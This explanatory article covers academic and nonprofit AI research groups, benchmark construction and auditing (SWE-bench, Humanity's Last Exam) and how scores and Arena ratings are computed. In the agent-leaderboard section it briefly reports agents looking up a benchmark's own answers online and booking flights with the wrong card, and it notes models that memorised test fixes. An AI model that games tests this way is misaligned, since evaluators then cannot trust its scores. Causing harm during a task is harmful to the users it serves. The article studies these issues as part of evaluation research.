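# University and Nonprofit Research Groups in AI Evaluation and Open Models

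## The research groups and how their work differs from that of AI companies

University and nonprofit research groups in artificial intelligence (AI) study, test and sometimes build the kind of systems that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell. The companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. The research groups write many of the tests that people use to compare systems, run many of the independent assessments, and train most of the models whose data and code are public.

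A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, using a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. A computer sets these numbers during training by repeatedly adjusting them so that the model fits its training data better. A language model learns from text in the first and largest stage, called pretraining. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and reason. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

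Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training data and code secret. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the data and code, and usually the checkpoints, so that others can retrace how the model was made. An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems.

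### Types of group

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of AI, and its Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) tests models and grades companies on how much they disclose. At Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI works on how to make AI systems act as people intend, and the university's computing laboratories have long produced widely used software. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy combines computer science and public policy. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and MIT run large programmes in both language models and robotics. Mila, in Montreal, brings together researchers from several Quebec universities. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, jointly trained a fully open language model called Apertus.

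Some nonprofits train models for other researchers to study. These include the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle and EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as an online volunteer group. Other nonprofits mostly test and measure. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assesses how well AI agents carry out long tasks and whether they could become dangerous. Transluce builds tools for examining models' behaviour, Epoch AI gathers data on models and the computing power behind them, and the Center for AI Safety writes benchmarks and does safety research. Policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI write mainly for officials and legislators. Some of these institutes, such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, are part of universities.

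Legal form and income distinguish these groups from AI companies better than research subject does, although a few well-known organisations have moved from one category to the other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists EleutherAI, METR and Berkeley's centre as sources of safety papers alongside Anthropic, Google Research, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

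Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, an existing nonprofit that lends a project its legal status. In January Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It said it was converting because demand for its evaluations would outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It raised money from venture investors and set up a product team, whose first aim is to monitor AI coding agents. Two seats on an eventual board of six or more will go to directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. Philanthropy still pays for part of the work. Regardless of how carefully Apollo runs its tests, it no longer belongs with the nonprofits, because the frontier companies whose models it evaluates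 are among the customers it hopes to sell to.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, also describes itself as a public benefit corporation. Arena, which ranks models by which answers users prefer, started in 2023 as a research project at Berkeley and is now a company too. By June its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

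### Who builds notable models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, or 91.6%. Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, one from academia alone, and two from other kinds of organisation. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11; Ai2 had one. Universities do better in the tally by organisation, which credits every participant. Tsinghua University in Beijing has four models in that tally, and at least three of them had partners outside academia, since academia alone produced only one.

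The data come from Epoch AI, so a university institute and a nonprofit between them supply the standard figure for how far companies dominate. A model needs to meet only one of several criteria. In its current documentation Epoch AI asks for one of the following:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
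- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark;
- historical importance, or comparable standing in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

Under the cost rule, the spending threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. Once a model has cost $500 million to train, another must cost more than $5 million to qualify on spending alone. A company can enter the list through its budget or its customers. University groups seldom have enough of either, so they usually have to beat a benchmark or gather citations. The number of citations required is not entirely clear, because Epoch AI's *AI Models* page gives the threshold as 1,000.

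Epoch's staff compile the list by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that it is not a census. The 2025 figures come from a snapshot taken on 12 February 2026, and later additions will change them. Coverage is best for language and vision models, and Epoch may take months to add less prominent models. When a developer releases a model in several sizes or many checkpoints, Epoch prefers the version that took the most computing power, so the count leaves out most of the output of a group that publishes small models and hundreds of checkpoints for others to compare. Epoch's own example of a model it would exclude comes from a study of how performance grows with scale. Like much academic research, the study used small models, in this case trained on board games, and did not try to beat any record.

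The AI Index figure is good evidence of who can afford to build large models but poor evidence of who does AI research, because it leaves out datasets, tests and papers. Academics write more AI papers than industry researchers do. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorted AI preprints by their authors' employers. Of 33,061 papers from 2024, 15,027 had only academic authors, 1,902 had only industry authors, and 6,412 had both. The study could not resolve the affiliations on the remaining 9,720, though checks on samples suggested that most of these were academic too.

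### What universities and companies study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of topics. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (CMU, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The papers come from a search of OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for titles and abstracts from January 2020 to March 2025 containing words such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex holds no papers from Anthropic and few from OpenAI, so the study also includes research from both companies' websites.

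To find the safety and reliability papers among them, they first kept every paper with at least one word from a long list that included "bias", "privacy", "testing" and "alignment". That roughly halved the set. A language model then judged whether each remaining paper belonged, and 1,178 survived, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. Finally, a language model put each paper into exactly one of eight categories on the strength of its title and abstract:

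- testing and evaluation;
- alignment, meaning work to make models behave as people intend;
- post-deployment risks and model traits;
- ethics and bias;
- safety of agents;
- interpretability and transparency;
- policy and governance;
- privacy and security.

For most comparisons, Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's ten authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received a fifth of a paper. On this measure, safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' generative AI papers and 16% of the companies'.

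Companies and universities differed more in the kind of safety work they did. The paper distinguishes pre-deployment research, which examines a model in the laboratory before release, from research on deployment, which studies what happens once people use it in products. Company research was concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, both mostly pre-deployment. Ethics and bias were far more prominent in the universities' work. The paper also reports a keyword search of all the generative AI papers for eight areas of risk in real use. These areas accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

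| Area | Examples of search words | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | phishing, disinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | hospital, clinician | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Commercial use | advertising, hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Effects on behaviour | persuasion, sycophancy | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
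| Disclosure | audits, model cards | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | copyright law, dataset licensing | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

*Paper counts from Strauss and colleagues, adjusted for authorship. Across all generative AI research the universities published about 2.3 papers for each company paper.*

The pattern across the rows matters more than the totals. Companies nearly matched the universities on accuracy, where faults directly annoy paying customers, and fell furthest behind on misinformation and medicine, where much of the harm would fall on other people. But the gap between 4% and 6% is small, and the universities hardly specialize in deployment. AI models that examined the testing and evaluation papers more closely judged that only about 15–35% dealt substantively with deployment, and the split was roughly the same for universities and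 companies.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and a preoccupation with existential risk, the danger that advanced AI will destroy humanity or permanently cripple its future. Their counts fit that explanation but cannot show whether it is correct, because a lack of data would produce a similar pattern among academics, who cannot study a product's users without records of what those users do.

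The counts also have weaknesses. The listed search words for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss an abstract about patients and diagnoses. Several papers on sycophancy, the habit some models have of telling users what they want to hear, were classified under alignment, and the authors had to separate them out. The paper names different OpenAI models as the classifier in different places, which makes the sorting harder to repeat. It also leaves out system cards, the documents companies publish with new models, which contain many of their test results. The comparison does not include nonprofits such as METR and Ai2. A count of papers also misses unpublished research, which may include a company's daily study of how people use its chatbot.

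No later study has repeated the comparison on newer papers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, in *IEEE Access*, but it uses the same sample and dates. Other recent counts measure somewhat different things, and they show how much the results depend on definitions.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety, using a narrower definition that excludes fairness and general reliability. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, while policy and governance had 26. The ranking of organisations depends on how papers are credited. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new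 researchers with mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). But Google DeepMind had at least one affiliated author on 107 papers, and OpenAI had at least one on 74. The classifier also applied a looser standard when crediting papers to Mila than to companies.

Those figures also cast some doubt on a remark by Strauss and colleagues that universities and companies seldom write papers together. Company researchers often join safety papers led by others, and among the 2024 preprints, mixed papers outnumbered industry-only ones by more than three to one.

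Deciding which papers count as "safety" research is the harder problem. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared its own classification with that of Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025), using 4,317 papers that appear in both collections. The two agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled ethics, but on only 27% of those they had labelled safety. *Whose Safety?* classified most of the rest as reliability (31%) or general machine learning (32%), because Roytburg and Miller count work on robustness and uncertainty as safety. Strauss and colleagues also define safety broadly, so their finding on ethics and bias is probably more reliable than their figure for the overall share of safety research.

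*Implementing AI Governance* (Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2026) reports a partly contrary result. It reviewed writing on how organisations govern their use of AI and found that academics leaned towards principles and pre-deployment matters, while grey literature (reports and guidance published outside journals) more often dealt with controls and oversight after deployment. The review covers management practice rather than the behaviour of language models, so the two results can both hold. Still, it is a reason not to assume that only academics study AI in real-world use.

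### Outputs and incentives

A doctoral student needs papers to graduate, and a professor needs them for promotion and grants. That gives academics a strong reason to publish early, and less reason to maintain a dataset or a piece of software once the paper is out. Papers bring a company reputation and recruits, but they also inform its rivals. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) says that Google DeepMind has introduced six-month embargoes and stricter internal review of papers, and no longer publishes technical details of its leading models. The institute's leaders, who wrote the piece, have a stake in the argument because they want more support for universities. Strauss and colleagues offer some support for it, having found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's papers between 2023 and 2024. But they also found notable declines at CMU, Berkeley and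 the University of Washington, where commercial secrecy is a less likely cause, so part of the drop may come from the way the publication catalogue gathers its records.

University and nonprofit groups have more credibility than AI companies when they test the companies' models. In *From Campus to Community Part 3*, Ruff (2026) points out that academic researchers created three of the most widely used benchmarks: MMMU, which combines images and text; GPQA, a set of very hard science questions; and SWE-bench, which asks models to fix faults in real software. Ruff, who chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, an organisation that hosts open-source projects, argues that regulators and the public have no reason to trust vendors' evaluations of their own models. Independence doesn't guarantee a good test, however, and a careless benchmark from a university can mislead as badly as a self-serving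 one from a company. Academic testers are also not always as independent as they look, because much academic work depends on companies for money, computing power and jobs.

The same concern affects how people read the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts an asterisk beside every reference that a for-profit AI company published or that has a majority of authors from such companies. Some interviewees in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, and a policy manager at a nonprofit preferred to fund university students, partly because universities provide ethical oversight. One participant, however, thought the AI safety community was prejudiced against traditional academia, believing that much of the good research had come from elsewhere.

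Companies and nonprofits also release weights for different reasons. A company may publish a model's weights to attract developers to build on its technology, while withholding the data and code that would help a competitor reproduce the model. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came out without their training code, and only four came out with code under an open-source licence. Companies also have a legal reason to withhold training data, since publishing it can invite copyright claims. Nonprofits such as Ai2 and EleutherAI train models so that other people can study how training works, and a model without its data would be of little use for that.

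Reports and policy briefs bring in little revenue directly. University institutes and nonprofits write them to inform officials and journalists, and to show funders that their work has an audience. Companies earn money from products, so they are most inclined to study what helps a product sell or prevents problems with it. Evaluations can also become products, as they have at Arena and Apollo. Paying customers may allow a group to run far more tests than a grant would, but the group then has a reason to keep those customers satisfied.

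University researchers' main advantage over company employees is the freedom to publish. That freedom is less useful without data, and companies hold the logs of what users ask, the reports of what went wrong, and the results of internal tests. Strauss and colleagues observe that academic partnerships with companies typically come with tight limits on access and require the company's approval before publication. A researcher who accepts such terms can study how a deployed system behaves but may be unable to publish the findings.

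## How researchers write and check a benchmark

To run a benchmark, a researcher needs access to a company's model but not to its user logs or internal tests. That helps explain why so many benchmarks come from universities and nonprofits. Researchers decide what ability to measure, collect tasks, check the answers, measure how well people do on the tasks, keep some tasks private, and publish the rest with a way of scoring them. Later, someone has to fix the benchmark or stop using it.

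Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench, which tests how well AI models repair software, in 2023. Humanity's Last Exam, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of very hard academic questions.

### Deciding what to measure

A benchmark's name often suggests a broader ability than its tasks test. For instance, researchers may present a set of school arithmetic problems as a test of "reasoning". Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot measure a trait such as personality directly, the way they can measure height.

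*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark authors deal with this problem. The Oxford-led team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword, and used a language model to discard unsuitable ones. Twenty-nine specialists then reviewed the rest, leaving 445 benchmarks. For each, they recorded how its authors defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their claims.

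Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 39% took at least some of their items from data that was easy to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others cannot easily tell whether a model's lead is due to chance. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

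Convenient material can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's success on them does not predict how well it will handle large ones. They also conclude that GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

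When two reviewers coded the same paper for the review, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it cannot show whether academics write better tests than companies do.

Researchers can also check validity statistically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions. Scores on different mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should separate mathematics from other abilities (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is harder to achieve with language models, because a stronger model tends to be better at almost everything. In the simplest statistical model, a benchmark score is x = λf + ε, where f is the hidden ability, λ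 is how strongly the score depends on that ability, and ε is error specific to the benchmark.

### Collecting the tasks

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a fault describes it in an "issue". A programmer then proposes a fix in a "pull request", often with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether part of the software works as intended.

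For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It must then write a change to the code, which counts as a solution if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that passed before. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, of which the programmer's fix changed about 33. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks when the researchers used a simple text search to choose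 which files to show it. It solved 4.8% when they gave it exactly the files that the programmer had edited.

This method takes little work and is easy to repeat with newer issues. But the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, so another good fix may fail them.

Humanity's Last Exam instead uses new questions written by experts. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how the organisers collected them in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. Each question needed a short answer that a computer could check. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone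 in a hummingbird supports.

Contributors to the benchmark presented in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, before submitting it. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, in case that model had guessed. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve these, and the organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection. The benchmark had 3,000 questions when it was first presented, and the public version now has 2,500.

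Keeping only the questions that current models fail makes a test hard, but it biases comparisons against the models used to choose the questions. Suppose models A and B can each answer half of 1,000 candidate questions, and the organisers keep the 500 that A got wrong. A now scores about zero. If B can answer 100 of those 500, it scores 20%, even though the two models did equally well on the full set.

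Filter models score a little above zero because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%. The exam's makers acknowledge that these low scores are partly by design and warn against reading much into small changes near zero. Comparisons between later models are fairer, although a model trained much like one of the filter models may fail on the same kinds of questions.

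### Checking the answers

A benchmark's answer key can be wrong, and so can the tests that some benchmarks use instead. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its risk assessments but suspected that some tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company worked with 93 Python developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task independently, and OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one of them found a serious problem.

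The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers judged that 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid fix, and 38.3% had descriptions that were too vague. One task's tests required a warning message with exact wording that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released 500 of the surviving tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set contains fewer long tasks, which may explain part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks were unfair, not just hard.

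OpenAI thus paid for a repair that the academic authors would have struggled to afford, and even that repair was incomplete. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's re-examination of 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. Another task described one fault, but its tests covered three. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed to solve, but the 82 flawed tasks make up at least 16.4% of the 500.

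Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam were not expected to verify every solution in full, and they spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for scientific research, used its own literature-search agent and independent experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers (FutureHouse's more exact figure is 29%) and supported about half. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

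Ríos traces the errors to the way the makers selected questions. The filter would concentrate them, because a model that answers correctly is still marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 bad ones. Filtering alone has raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%.

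The exam's makers replied with their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions. They found expert disagreement on about 18% of them, or 25% if they counted every question that even one reviewer disputed. They argued that a lone reviewer may miss an old paper that settles the matter, that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. They also audited 200 questions and estimated disagreement across the whole public exam at 15.4%.

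These objections have some merit, because a conflict with published papers does not prove an answer wrong. But the makers' procedure also took input from the question writers, who had reason to defend their work. Even by the makers' lowest estimate, more than one question in seven is in doubt.

Errors on this scale limit how high an honest score can go. Let e be the share of questions with wrong keys, a the share of the sound questions that a model answers correctly, and m the share of the wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Then:

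score = a(1 − e) + em

A perfect solver has a = 1. Its answers never match the wrong keys, so m is zero and its score is 1 − e. If e is 15.4%, the solver loses credit on 385 of the 2,500 questions and scores 84.6%. This limit is approximate because some disputed answers are correct and a good answer would still earn credit on some flawed questions.

| Source of estimate | Questions or tasks | Share flawed or disputed (e) | Highest score for a perfect solver (1 − e) |
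|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' audit | Whole public exam | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Makers' review | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% | 82% |
| Makers' review, one dissenter enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% | 75% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | 29% | 71% |
| OpenAI's 2026 audit | SWE-bench Verified | at least 16.4% | at most 83.6% |

*The last column treats every flawed or disputed item as one that a perfect solver would lose.*

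Wrong answer keys also shrink the gaps between models. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, models that answer 90% and 95% of the other questions correctly would score 76.1% and 80.4%, so a five-point difference becomes about four.

### Setting a human baseline

To say that a model performs above or below human level, researchers need to give people the same tasks under similar conditions. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with people.

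SWE-bench Verified has a rough substitute for a human baseline. Developers who did not attempt the fixes estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer, putting 196 of the 500 tasks at under 15 minutes and only 45 at over an hour. These estimates assume that the engineer finds a solution, but OpenAI expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks.

Comparing models with humans is even harder on Humanity's Last Exam, whose main results list only models. The exam covers more than 100 subjects, so any one expert would fail most of it, but its contributors together should be able to answer nearly all of it. Whether a score is "above human level" therefore depends on which humans it is compared with.

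### Keeping items private

If test questions or answers end up in a model's training data, its score may reflect memory rather than ability. This problem, called contamination, can happen by accident because companies train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Researchers can add a canary string to a benchmark, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the test and filter it out of their training data. They can also keep some questions secret.

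Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions as well as a public one. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, it has probably learned something specific to the public set. After the release, the team collected thousands more submissions and used them to create a second private set.

Keeping answers private makes them harder for outsiders to check. FutureHouse could audit the answers only because they were public. Private questions also offer less protection if a company being tested can see them, a concern that arose when OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark.

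SWE-bench is especially exposed to contamination because the issues and their fixes were on the internet before the benchmark existed. Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing models' results on tasks from before and after 2023. Most models did about equally well on both. Claude 2, for example, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones when shown the files that needed editing.

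By 2026, OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task in SWE-bench Verified, over up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. Because GPT-5 had seen the correct fixes, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

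Contamination can also hide the effect of bad tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced the parameter. This kind of memory raises m in the formula above, so a contaminated model can score higher than a perfect solver that has never seen the test. OpenAI's evidence shows that the models had memorised some tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

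### Publishing, repairing and retiring the test

Researchers publish a benchmark's tasks together with software for running and scoring them. A score depends on this setup as well as on the model. On a 300-task version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold (the software that lets a model search files and edit code) and 28.3% with a better one. Humanity's Last Exam used another language model, o3-mini, to decide whether each answer matched the answer key.

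Once a test is public, people find faults in it. Humanity's Last Exam offered rewards for reporting errors and removed questions that a model could easily answer with a web search. According to Scale Labs, it replaced some of these with questions from a backup pool. It also promised a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling.

Scores on the exam have risen quickly. In early 2025, the best result on the full question set was o1's 8.0%, and Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of that year. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 25.3% in the makers' own test. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

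Models have clearly become much better at such questions, but the increase from 8.0% to 74.2% somewhat overstates the improvement. The makers had used o1 as a filter, which lowered its score. The newest result allows tools, and the questions have been public for almost two years. However, if 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that scores 74.2% has answered about 88% of the sound questions correctly. The exam is therefore closer to saturation, the point at which top scores are too high to separate models, than the raw score suggests.

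The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The company Artificial Analysis tested Claude Opus 5.5 on it in October 2026 and reported a score of 68%. Comparing this score with Anthropic's 74.2% does not show which set is harder, because the models and setups were different. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists HLE-Diamond among its main tests and the original exam under "Legacy Evaluations".

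SWE-bench Verified reached its limit sooner. In the six months before OpenAI's February 2026 analysis, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, close to the ceiling of about 83.6% that the flawed tasks imply. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores, recommended that other companies do the same, and suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its checks found fewer and milder signs of contamination in that benchmark.

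OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people measure coding ability, but it was criticising a benchmark it had helped to build, and it published examples that others can check. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though it still has a version that uses 484 of the 500 tasks. No one has the authority to withdraw a public benchmark, so an old test can stay in use long after its faults are known.

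A high score can also hide weaknesses that another scoring method would reveal. Unlike the Last Exam, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The Google team wrote 544 prompts and made only about a fifth of them public. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently, over repeated attempts and across groups of four closely related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%.

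## How test results are turned into scores and rankings

Two groups can run the same benchmark on the same model and publish different scores. Each has to write a prompt, decide whether to include worked examples, choose which tools the model may use, and limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) it may write. A model that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer usually gets no credit.

A program then has to find the answer in the model's output, a step called parsing. If the program looks for a line beginning with "Answer:" and the model ends with "so the correct option is B", the program marks the answer wrong even if B is right. A model that solves 80% of the questions but words one in ten of those answers this way scores 72%, and it can rank below a weaker model that keeps to the expected format.

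### Running every model the same way

EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, free software that sets these choices in advance. For each benchmark, a file specifies the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples, the method of extracting an answer and the scoring formula. Other researchers can then repeat a test with the same settings, or at least see which settings differ. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. On multiple-choice questions, the harness can avoid parsing by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability. Testers cannot see those probabilities for many commercial models, so they have to let the model write an answer and then parse it.

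Developers had been choosing which benchmarks to report, and some well-known models had no test in common. In 2022, Stanford's CRFM addressed this with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which put 30 models through a shared set of tests under the same conditions. Besides accuracy, it measured such things as bias, toxicity, speed and whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right.

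Testing models with the same setup makes their scores comparable, but a prompt that suits one model may hinder another. A standardised score is therefore best read as performance under common conditions, which may be well below the best a model can do.

Agents make standardisation harder because they work through many steps and rely on a scaffold that supplies instructions and tools such as a web browser. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a common testing system for agents, built by a Princeton-led team. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and using hundreds of virtual machines in parallel cut the time from weeks to hours.

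For four of the models, the team compared a low or zero reasoning setting with a high one. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning left accuracy the same or made it worse. The abstract's claim that accuracy fell in most cases is slightly overstated, since the 21 include ties. The high setting limited Anthropic's models to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which is very little for agents that often use hundreds of thousands of tokens on a task. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that more reasoning always helps, but it didn't test the effect of a far larger allowance.

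The choice of scaffold had large effects. On a test of navigating live websites, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 to run, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, and their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a ranking that used only one of the two would have favoured one company.

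Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the agents' logs, and found problems that the scores had hidden:

- AssistantBench, a test of web research, told agents to return a blank if they could not find an answer. The scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as a failure separately. Some models returned an explanation of why they were abstaining, which lowered their scores.
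- In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's own answers online.
- Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. On such tests, a harmful mistake and a refusal to answer can both score zero.
- One scaffold from a benchmark's official software included real test items among its examples. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and threw the results out.

### Ranking models by votes

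Many requests to chatbots, such as for a poem or advice, have no answer key. Chatbot Arena, the Berkeley project now called Arena, uses votes instead. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the probability that A wins is:

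P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A is rated 100 points above model B, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%, of their contests. A 200-point lead implies 76%, and a 400-point lead implies 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged.

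The formula rates all models on a single scale. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, it predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Researchers can therefore rank many models from a limited number of votes. But a single rating averages over everything visitors ask, so a model that wins at poetry and loses at programming may get about the same rating as one that does the reverse.

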